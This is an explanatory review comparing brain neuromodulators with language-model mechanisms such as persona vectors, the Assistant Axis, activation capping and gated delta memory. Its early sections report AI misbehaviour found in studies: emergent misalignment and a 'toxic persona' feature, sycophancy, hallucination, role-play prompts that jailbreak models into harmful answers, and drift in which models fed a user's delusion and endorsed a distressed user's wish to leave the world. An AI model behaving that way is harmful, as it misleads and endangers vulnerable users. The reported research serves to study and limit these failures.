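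In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models, using training examples full of either sycophancy or hallucination (made-up facts). Ordinary fine-tuning raised the trained trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the levels after fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
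|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The method therefore limited the traits but did not prevent them. It hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test, but it affected whether the models refused harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 61% to 22% on the Llama model and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model. The vector thus had a larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination examples had weakened refusals and the steering counteracted that. Each result comes from a single training run.

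### A villain in the training data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, a striking change in a model's character after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. This tool splits a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at once.

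Researchers compared the average activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with the 1,000 that looked most relevant. Ten features had a strong effect on misaligned behaviour. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misaligned behaviour.

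Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains. Amplifying a villain makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, so it is an easy way for fine-tuning to fit examples of either. It also makes the villain's other behaviors more likely.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Training on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The feature may be less reliable as a warning of other kinds of misbehaviour, because the researchers selected it using models they already knew to be misaligned.

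Follow-up studies in 2026 largely support this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. It strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and assistant identity. Without any such fine-tuning, steering Gemma 3 27B with one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its answers misaligned. Steering with random features almost never had such an effect.

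Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker dimensions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random dimensions had no effect. However, removing the reckless-speaker dimensions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. Nadaf also used the first training step to forecast the later shift towards misaligned answers, and the forecast correlated with the actual shift at 0.77 to 0.80. But the forecast mostly captured how easily the model's answers to a given question shift under any fine-tuning, harmful or not.

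Harmful fine-tuning seems to damage a model's ability to portray characters in general, as well as making its default character worse, so a change in the strength of one character may not fully explain its effects. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again in the same role.

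### The Assistant Axis

These changes are all to the weights, and they last until someone trains the model again. A tonic level also varies while the synapses, or in a model the weights, stay the same. To see whether a model's character varies in this way, researchers need to measure how far it is from its default at each point in a conversation.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this default is itself a character. They compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, and see post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the Assistant lies among other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

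In one study, researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They discarded the answers that did not fit the role and averaged the residual stream over the rest to get a role vector. Then they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most.

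The first principal component was nearly the same in all three models. At one end were roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan, and at the other were evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was close to the second end. If the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the edge on this component, but at least 0.27 from either edge on each of the next nine. Since the first component is not guaranteed to have this meaning in every model, Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis directly:

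Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take a role literally. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis also works in models that have had no post-training, so it is not purely a product of post-training. In those models, steering towards the Assistant end favours helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants.

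### Conversations that move a model

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice all had this effect.

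The drift sometimes led to harmful replies. In one conversation, Qwen moved down the axis as a user became convinced that the model was conscious. When the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

Other studies found different patterns of drift. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes an "immersive simulation mode", in which a model speaks as a character rather than as a detached assistant. When users expressed strong emotions, a small Gemma model sometimes entered this mode at once, while a Llama model drifted into it over several turns. Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.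 The model was losing a persona that its system prompt had assigned. Lu and colleagues report that Li and colleagues traced this loss to declining attention to the prompt.

Drift also occurs in coding, at least by one measure. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of real coding sessions at various points and asked off-topic questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. Models often named a favourite after real sessions, but tended to say they had no preferences after meaningless filler text of the same length. Seventeen of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like an assistant. This is compatible with the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant end, because Ding and colleagues measured answers to personal questions, not activations during the work itself.

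### Limiting the drift

To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. At certain layers, they replaced the residual stream h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest level allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the level h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the level up to 5. If the level is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the typical level of the default Assistant, and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

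They tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and both models suggested that distressed users turn to other people.

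### A comparison with tonic levels

The Assistant Axis resembles a tonic neuromodulator level in the breadth of its effects. A single number, the model's position along the axis, affects how the model describes itself, how it writes, whether it refuses a harmful request and how it treats a vulnerable user. This number can also stay low for many turns of a conversation.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's default position towards one region of the space of characters but ties the model there only loosely. Individual traits also have default levels, which follow what training has encouraged, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). For some traits the standard method cannot extract a direction, but researchers can recover one by transferring a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model. The paper presents persona vectors as a map of a model's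 character rather than a set of sliders.

It is less clear whether the level persists by itself or only follows the text. In the conversations Lu and colleagues studied, the content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect) but predicted the change from the previous answer poorly (R² of 0.10). The researchers conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. But a user who is distressed on turn eight was probably also distressed on turn seven, so the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation. A better test would end very different conversations with the same message.

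The results of Ding and colleagues also suggest that drift comes from the text in the model's context rather than from a slow build-up. Drift was often present at the earliest point they measured, whereas a slow build-up should grow with the length of a session. Shuffled text from real sessions, or text from an unrelated session, produced similar drift. Replacing the older part of a session with a summary did not reliably reset the model, but inserting one short exchange in the expected style usually did.

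The axis meets the criterion of modulation less well because it carries content about a character. A model's position on the axis is a single number, which partly hides this content. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Its behaviour therefore depends on which character it has moved towards as well as how far it has moved. A trait vector, such as the one for sycophancy, is even more specific. Noradrenaline, by contrast, can make a person more alert to whatever is happening without giving them a particular character.

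The comparison is also weak on self-control. The brain limits its own noradrenaline, partly through receptors on the axons that release it, whereas in a language model researchers compute the axis, choose τ and apply the cap. τ is also a lower limit rather than a set point, because the cap leaves higher levels unchanged. The closest example of natural recovery came when Qwen was playing a criminal information broker. After the user made several requests for ordinary explanations, Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful question about half the time. But the user's requests caused this return, and nothing suggests that Qwen would have recovered if the user had kept asking about the broker's past.

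### Two opposed characters

Writing a scene for two opposed characters, such as a cruel interrogator and a gentle prisoner, is a hard case for any account in which a model has one global persona level. Suppose cruelty is +1 in the interrogator's lines and −1 in the prisoner's, and the model keeps a slow running level:

level ← 0.9 × level + 0.1 × cruelty of the current line

When the interrogator and the prisoner take turns, the level settles into a swing between about +0.05 and −0.05, so both characters would sound almost equally mild. A level that changed completely with each line would keep them distinct, but it would hold no trace of the interrogator's cruelty while the prisoner spoke, even though the prisoner should sound afraid of it.

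Language models avoid both problems by representing the characters separately. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a four-sentence description that implied one trait, such as "brave" or "calm". They trained a classifier to read the traits from the activations at the end of each sentence. At almost every point, it could identify the current character's trait, and it could usually identify the previous character's trait from the same token. Bogdan and Lindsey found that the model stored the two traits along largely unrelated directions, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

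These slots are tied to positions in the text, not to particular characters. The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and neither was reserved for the assistant. The same is true of emotion directions. The model also uses the two slots together when it has to detect that neighbouring characters have opposite traits.

The arrangement has limits. To answer a question such as "Who is the tall one?", the model attended to the tokens that first described the tall character instead of using the prior-entity slot, although the slot contained the answer. Many models, including GPT-4o, also fail on sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which tie two people to one word in different ways, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can handle them.

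Steering can switch a character's manner from turn to turn, but someone has to decide when each switch happens. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), researchers changed the activity of one neuron to make a character alternate between warm and cool replies. Three raters judged that the character moved in the planned direction on 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. When a model writes two characters without steering, it has to switch manner itself at every change of speaker.

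Persona directions are more like a novelist's ideas about characters than like a tonic level of noradrenaline. A novelist can write both an interrogator and a prisoner with one level of noradrenaline because the chemical represents neither character. The novelist's ideas about them are in the activity of particular neurons, so this example doesn't support comparing persona directions with tonic levels.

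The Assistant Axis might still act as a shared background level if it reflects the fact that the model is telling a story, regardless of which character is speaking. Danilov and colleagues found that a model playing a role in conversation keeps many of the features associated with the Assistant, but characters in its written stories lack them. Researchers could measure the model's position on the axis line by line as it writes the interrogation scene. If the position stayed low for both speakers, that would suggest a lasting storytelling state. If it jumped whenever the speaker changed, the axis would be tracking the current character.

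## Networks that gate their own plasticity

Temperature, prompts and steering change a network's behavior without changing its weights. In a brain, neuromodulators also control how much synapses change, and the modulation criterion includes this kind of control. Some artificial networks compute a signal that sets how much their own connections or memory change. Since 2025, a form of this control has spread among open-weight language models.

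### The three-factor rule

In the simplest theory of learning in the brain, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse becomes stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. If x is the activity before the synapse and y the activity after it, the weight changes by η·x·y, where η is a fixed rate. This strengthens every coincidence, useful or not. A three-factor rule replaces the fixed rate with a modulatory signal M:

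change in weight = M · x · y

Suppose x·y is 1 at one synapse, 0.5 at a second and 0 at a third. If M is 0.2 at all three, their weights change by 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If M is 0, none of the weights change. A single broadcast signal can therefore produce different changes at different synapses, because each change also depends on the synapse's own x·y.

Rewards often arrive after the activity that earned them has faded. Synapses seem to handle this delay with an eligibility trace, a temporary mark left when the two neurons they connect are active together. *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which this mark led to an actual change in the synapse's strength only if dopamine arrived within about a second.

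### A network that computes its own M

Earlier researchers had used simulated evolution to design small networks with modulated plasticity. Miconi and colleagues trained such networks by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. In their design, the connection from neuron i to neuron j has a fixed weight w and a plastic part H, which a coefficient a scales:

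xⱼ(t) = tanh( Σᵢ (wᵢⱼ + aᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ(t)) xᵢ(t−1) )

H starts at zero in every episode, such as one game. With simple modulation, it follows the three-factor rule, and "clip" keeps it between −1 and 1:

Hᵢⱼ(t+1) = clip( Hᵢⱼ(t) + M(t) xᵢ(t−1) xⱼ(t) )

With retroactive modulation, joint activity first goes into an eligibility trace E:

Eᵢⱼ(t+1) = (1 − η) Eᵢⱼ(t) + η xᵢ(t−1) xⱼ(t)

Hᵢⱼ(t+1) = clip( Hᵢⱼ(t) + M(t) Eᵢⱼ(t) )

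Suppose η is 0.2 and two neurons are both fully active for one step, then silent. The trace rises to 0.2, then fades to 0.16 and 0.128 over the next two steps. If M is 1 at that point, H increases by 0.128. With simple modulation, the same late signal would have no effect because the neurons are silent by then.

The network itself outputs M. Gradient descent across many episodes sets w, a, η and the connections that produce M. Within an episode, only H and the neurons' activity change. The recurrent network of Wang and colleagues adapted to new rewards through its activity alone, and H adds a second kind of memory.

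One test imitated an experiment on animals. In each episode of about 15 trials, the network received pairs of cues drawn from four random patterns and had to indicate whether each pair included a target cue. Only rewards of 1 and −1 indicated which cue was the target. Networks with either kind of modulation learned the task, but networks with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity did not. In a second test, the networks had to find a hidden reward in a maze and return to it from random places. Modulated networks collected more reward than networks with unmodulated plasticity.

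The third test was predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 929,000 words for training. The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design common before transformers. The measure was perplexity, where lower is better.

| Size and plasticity | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 4.8 million parameters, none | 104.26 |
| 4.8 million, unmodulated | 103.80 |
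| 4.8 million, simple modulation | 102.65 |
| 4.8 million, retroactive modulation | 102.48 |
| 24.2 million parameters, none | 62.48 |
| 24.2 million, simple modulation | 61.44 |

Modulation lowered perplexity by about 1.7% at both sizes. Extra parameters can't explain this, because Miconi and colleagues shrank the plastic networks slightly to compensate. In the smaller networks, most of the gain came from modulation rather than plasticity alone. The advantage of retroactive over simple modulation was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The gain is small and the text is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about modern language models.

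Each LSTM layer had one modulatory neuron. In the smaller networks, every plastic connection also had a learned weight that scaled this neuron's signal, much as receptors determine how a cell responds to a chemical. In preliminary tests, networks did worse with a single modulatory neuron for the whole network or a separate one for each unit.

Backpropamine satisfies the six criteria better than anything in an ordinary transformer. A single number, M, reaches many connections and changes how they learn. Each connection can respond differently, the effect outlasts the signal, and the network sets M itself. In the first two tests, M could also depend on reward, because reward was one of the network's inputs.

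### The gated delta rule

Many recent language models contain a mechanism that closely resembles the three-factor rule. In ordinary attention, the key-value cache grows with the text, while linear attention gives each head a memory matrix S of fixed size. The basic version stores a token by adding the product of its value and key, v kᵀ, to S, and reads the memory by multiplying S by a query. Researchers call such a matrix fast weights because it acts like connection strengths that change while the network runs.

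The basic version is close to Hebb's rule and has the same fault, since it stores everything with equal strength. A matrix of fixed size can keep only a limited number of memories apart, and after that they blur together. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, proposed the gated delta rule to manage the limited space. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, sets it out as a series of steps at each token:

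1. Fade the whole memory: S ← αS
2. Compare the new value with what the memory holds for this key: e = v − Sk
3. Write part of the difference: S ← S + β e kᵀ
4. Read the memory with the query: y = Sq

Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. The third step has the form of a three-factor rule. The key is the activity before the synapse, the error e takes the place of the activity after it, and β is the modulatory signal.

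If the key has length 1 and the memory holds the value m for it, the new value is

m ← α(1 − β)m + βv

Suppose m is 4 and the new value v is 10. The last column shows what happens to a value of 6 stored under an unrelated key, one at right angles to the first.

| α | β | Value for this key (was 4) | Value for the unrelated key (was 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 6 |
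| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3 |

β affects only what the memory holds for the current key, while α affects everything in that head's memory. In the last row the stored value moves away from 10, because fading removes 2 and writing adds back only 0.8. But new content makes up 36% of the result, compared with 22% in the first row. The proportion matters more than the size, since Qwen's layers normalise whatever they read from the memory.

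Yang and colleagues tested what each gate contributes by hiding an item in a long text and asking for it at the end. They compared three models of 1.3 billion parameters. One could control only writing, one only fading, and one both. These are the success rates at about 4,000 tokens:

| Hidden item and surrounding text | β only | α only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey in repetitive text | 99.0% | 65.4% | 91.4% |
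| A number in essays | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| A long random code in essays | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

Repetitive text contains little worth storing, so fading only weakens the memory of the passkey. Essays fill the memory with other material, and a model that cannot fade that material loses the number. The random code is hard for all three models to retrieve at this length, but at half the length the model with both gates found it 84% of the time, and the other two each found it about 47% of the time.

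### Write strength and acetylcholine

With α = 1, the rule becomes m ← m + β(v − m). Doya's reinforcement learner and Yu and Dayan's model use the same update. Here β corresponds to Doya's learning rate, which he proposed that acetylcholine controls. (Doya used the letter β for the inverse temperature.) Yang and colleagues also call β an adaptive learning rate, because writing to the memory is one step of gradient descent on the error in what the memory returns. If Doya's hypothesis is right, β and acetylcholine therefore share a function.

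They do not share a mechanism. Each head in a gated delta layer computes its own β by applying learned weights and a sigmoid function to the normalised residual stream at the current token, and the result can change completely at the next token. Qwen's 397-billion-parameter model has 60 layers, of which 45 are gated delta layers with 64 value heads each, according to its model card. The model therefore has 2,880 memories, each with its own α and β at every token.

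β also lacks some of the information that should determine a learning rate. In Yu and Dayan's model, acetylcholine rises when the observer's estimate is uncertain. In the gated delta rule, β depends on the current token and not on the state of the memory it controls. Yang and colleagues explain that modern gates leave out this dependence so that training can process many tokens in parallel. A layer can still get some indirect information about uncertainty from the residual stream, to which earlier layers have added their results.

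The fading gate somewhat resembles noradrenaline. When the subject of a text changes, a low α can clear old material quickly, much as a burst of noradrenaline in Yu and Dayan's model makes the observer rely less on an old estimate. But each head has its own α, just as it has its own β.

The gates could still act together, because all those in a layer receive the same residual stream. Researchers could record β in every head while a model processes ordinary text and measure how much of the variation one common factor explains. If thousands of gates opened together when the text changed subject, the model would have learned something like a broadcast signal for learning, although its design doesn't require one.

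### Open-weight models that use it

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Qwen report's model, uses gated delta layers for three of every four layers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and its November successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. GLM-5.3-Flash uses such layers for 34 of its 45, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter research model, also uses gated delta layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*.

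In the Kimi variant, each dimension of the key fades at its own rate, so a head can keep some features and forget others. The variant is therefore further from a broadcast signal, although a single β per head still controls writing, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

Such layers are common, but most models don't use them. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 23 of 138 catalogued models in the category that includes them. That category also covers Lightning attention, whose memory fades at a fixed rate and which has no delta rule, so fewer than 23 of the models have such layers. Two recent releases, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4, are not in the category.

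Developers adopted these layers mainly to process long texts more efficiently, but quality may improve as well. The Qwen team trained three 25-billion-parameter models that differed in three quarters of their attention layers. The average score on nine tests was 49.9 with full attention in every layer, 51.2 with attention in those layers limited to the last 128 tokens, and 53.8 with gated delta layers in their place. Since limited attention also beat full attention, the gates may not account for all of the improvement.

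The remaining quarter of the layers keep ordinary attention or a sparse version of it, because a model cannot retrieve every detail exactly from a fixed-size memory. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a model with only gated delta layers averaged 30.6% on retrieving facts from real documents, against 37.0% for an ordinary transformer. Two models that mixed recurrent layers with attention scored 39.0% and 40.1%.

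In these hybrid models, the memory matrix carries information from one token to the next, along with the text and the key-value cache. Unlike cache entries, its contents can fade by themselves. In a head where α stays at 0.99, a system prompt would fade to 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. With α at 0.999, this would take 1,000 tokens. An experimenter can't remove the prompt from the matrix later, because each subsequent write depended on what was already there.

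### Writing what is surprising

The gated delta rule writes more when the new value differs more from the stored one, but β does not depend on that difference. *Titans* (2025) gives surprise a larger role. Its long-term memory is a small neural network inside the model, whose weights change as the model processes text. At each token, the model calculates how these weights would have to change for the memory to return the right value for the current key. This gradient is the measure of surprise. If the memory already returns the right value, the gradient is close to zero and the weights change little.

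An event can be worth remembering even if only its first few words are surprising. The design therefore adds a share of past surprise to the present one:

surprise(t) = η × surprise(t−1) − θ × gradient(t)

memory(t) = (1 − α) × memory(t−1) + surprise(t)

If η is 0.9 and one token causes a change of 1 in some weight, the next two tokens bring further changes of 0.9 and 0.81, even if they are entirely predictable. The memory works alongside attention over a limited window and alongside fixed parameters that hold knowledge about the task. *Titans* reports that the design can handle more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that these results are hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open. A successor, *ATLAS* (2025), measures the surprise of a whole stretch of text instead of one token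 at a time.

Locus coeruleus neurons, which release noradrenaline, also respond to novel and unexpected events. But the step size θ is a closer counterpart to a neuromodulator than the gradient is, because it only scales the change to the memory. The gradient has a separate number for every weight in the memory and specifies what to write. Surprise also differs from value, since a random serial number is very surprising but usually unimportant, and a safety warning can be important even when it is familiar. In Backpropamine, M could learn to track either surprise or reward, because training shaped it to improve performance on the network's task.

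### One controller for a whole network

Two other designs control plasticity across an entire network. Both are for image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, a setting called continual learning. Such networks often lose plasticity as they learn, which makes each new task harder.

Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, added a controller that reads the current image and a short description of every neuron, including its position and recent activity. In most tests the controller was a one-layer transformer with 5% to 8% of all the parameters. It sends each neuron four numbers. Two of them mix the neuron's current weights θ with a slow-moving average φ of its past weights:

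weights in use = a₁θ + a₂φ

The third sets how strongly the neuron responds to negative input, and the fourth is added to its output. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, at the end of each task.

| Benchmark | Best earlier method for continual learning | NeuMoSync |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, random labels | 38.2 | 64.7 |
| MNIST handwritten digits, random labels | 36.4 | 58.7 |
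| CIFAR-10, labels swapped between classes | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| MNIST, pixels rearranged | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes in each task | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, new classes in each task | 84.3 | 86.4 |

The gains are largest with random labels, where the network must memorise arbitrary answers and no fact from one task helps with the next. NeuMoSync was no faster than the other methods when it started from scratch. Its advantage came from training on earlier tasks, which suggests that it had learned how to memorise.

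The comparison makes NeuMoSync look somewhat better than it is. An ordinary vision transformer averaged 60.4% on the first benchmark, although it fell to 47.2% by the last tenth of the tasks, when NeuMoSync was at 69.3%. ANML, an older method with a neuromodulatory network trained in advance on similar tasks, did slightly better than NeuMoSync on the last two benchmarks and far worse on random labels. NeuMoSync also needs stored examples to avoid forgetting, which it was not mainly designed to prevent.

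The controller is central, but it produces many signals rather than broadcasting one, about 800 numbers per image for a network with two layers of 100 neurons. It applies the same function to every neuron's description, and accuracy depended heavily on this sharing. Average accuracy on the first benchmark fell from 64.7% to 47.5% with a controller that did not share its parameters across neurons, but only to 63.3% with a different kind of controller that did. A shared rule whose effect depends on the neuron resembles one chemical acting on cells with different receptors.

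Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, used a true broadcast signal, inspired by bursts of noradrenaline. A single gain g multiplies the network's weights. After each batch of training images, it changes according to the entropy H of the network's answers, which is high when the network is unsure:

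g ← r g + (1 − r) + c H

Here r sets how slowly the gain returns to its baseline of 1, and c sets the size of the burst. Suppose r is 0.9, c is 0.1 and the network assigns equal probability to four classes, so that H is 1.39. If the probabilities stayed equal, the gain would approach 2.39. Once the network assigned all the probability to one class, the gain would fall to about 1.5 within ten batches.

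The gain also changes how fast the network learns. It multiplies both the gradient that reaches each weight and the effect of the changed weight on the output. The same error therefore moves the effective weights g² times as far, or 5.7 times as far at a gain of 2.39. A single number thus sets both the gain, as in adaptive gain theory, and the learning rate, which Doya assigned to acetylcholine.

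The researchers wanted to reduce the stability gap, a temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks when a new one begins. The drop occurs even when the training data still include all the old examples, as they did here. The table gives the average size of the drop over five runs, as a percentage of the earlier accuracy. The last three columns show results for standard training methods.

| Benchmark | Gain bursts | Plain gradient descent | With momentum | Adam |
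|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, new classes | 1.7 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes | 13.4 | 24.1 | 42.5 | 31.0 |
| mini-ImageNet, new classes | 30.0 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
| MNIST, rotated images | 5.4 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100, changing image types | 22.4 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 25.6 |

Plain gradient descent is the fairest comparison, because Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues built their method by adding the gain to it. Only the CIFAR-10 difference from plain gradient descent clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The bursts also raised final accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 43.0% to 48.3%. Adam matched or slightly beat the bursts on final accuracy in three of the five benchmarks, but its accuracy dropped more during training.

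An experiment on MNIST separated the effects of gain and learning rate. When the researchers applied the same signal to the learning rate alone, the network learned new classes well but had the largest average drop of any version they compared. Changing the gain while the network computes its answers therefore seems to matter as well.

The two designs respond to a new task in opposite ways. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues raise the gain on all the weights. NeuMoSync learned its own response. When the task changed, the average size of a₁ fell sharply, which temporarily reduced the influence of the current weights. Success with one of these designs is therefore poor evidence that noradrenaline works the same way.

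### Temporary memory and lasting change

These systems differ in how many signals control plasticity and in how long the resulting changes last.

| System | Controlling signals | What they change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropamine | One per network or layer | The plastic part of each connection | One episode |
| Gated delta layers | Two or more per head at every token | A memory matrix | Until the program clears the memory |
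| Titans | Step sizes and fading rates for one memory module | The weights of that module | Until the program clears the memory |
| NeuMoSync | Four per neuron for each image | The weights in use, and through them what training changes | The mix lasts for one image, the training permanently |
| Gain bursts | One per network | The gain, and the size of training updates | The gain fades over many batches, the training permanently |

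Whether gated delta layers have plasticity depends partly on how one describes them. S can be described as plastic because it maps keys to values like a weight matrix, and the network updates it by a learning rule. But basic linear attention gives exactly the same output if the program instead stores every key and value and sums the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. In that form S is a compressed key-value cache, and few people would call updating a cache a change in the network's connections. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so one cannot tell from the equations alone which is right.

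The program starts each new conversation with an empty memory and the same weights for computing α and β. *ATLAS* uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because normally no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Backpropamine's plastic connections also return to zero between episodes, but each episode represents an animal's lifetime, and nothing resets the connections during it.

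In ordinary language-model training, a single number, the global learning rate, affects learning throughout the network. Engineers usually set it by a schedule, so the network doesn't control it. Gain bursts show how a network's own uncertainty could adjust such a number, but this has been shown only in small image classifiers during training. A language model with gated delta layers controls its own plasticity at every token while in use, but it does so through thousands of separate gates, which affect only a temporary memory.

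## Whether any of these mechanisms regulates motivation

A hungry animal looks for food, works for it, keeps trying when it fails and stops when it has had enough. Neuromodulators contribute to all of these behaviors, and Sinmez and colleagues list motivation among the things a diffuse signal can alter. Several mechanisms in language models also change what a model does, but no one has shown that any of them regulates motivation as hunger does, though the "desperate" direction in Claude comes closest.

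### The parts of motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) describes motivation as the process that starts, guides and maintains goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists also use the concept to explain why people give up an activity when their interest fades. Motivation therefore has at least four parts: what an animal pursues, how vigorously it acts, how long it persists and when it stops. These can vary separately. For example, a heron that waits motionless for an hour for a fish is persistent but not vigorous.

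| Part of motivation | Neuromodulators in leading theories | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What to pursue | Bursts of dopamine teach which actions bring reward | Training and the prompt |
| How vigorously | Tonic dopamine | Effort setting |
| How long | Serotonin | Effort setting, and the model's own choice to continue |
| When to stop | Possibly serotonin | The model ends its answer or reaches a limit |

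### Tonic dopamine and vigour

Acting quickly brings the next reward sooner but uses more energy. Boureau and Dayan (2010), in *Opponency Revisited*, explain how an animal should balance the two. Time has a cost, which is the reward that the animal could on average have earned in it. Suppose an action that takes τ seconds costs a/τ in energy, and the animal earns an average reward of r̄ per second. The total cost is

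a/τ + r̄τ

which is lowest when τ = √(a/r̄). If a is 4 and r̄ is 1, the animal should take 2 seconds. If r̄ rises to 4, it should take 1 second. Rich surroundings should therefore speed up everything an animal does, including actions that have nothing to do with the rewards. In a 2007 theory by Niv and colleagues, tonic dopamine carries this average. If they are right, one slowly changing number sets the pace of many kinds of behaviour.

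### Serotonin as dopamine's opponent

An earlier theory gave tonic dopamine almost the opposite role. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, started from a version of the reward prediction error for tasks that never end:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

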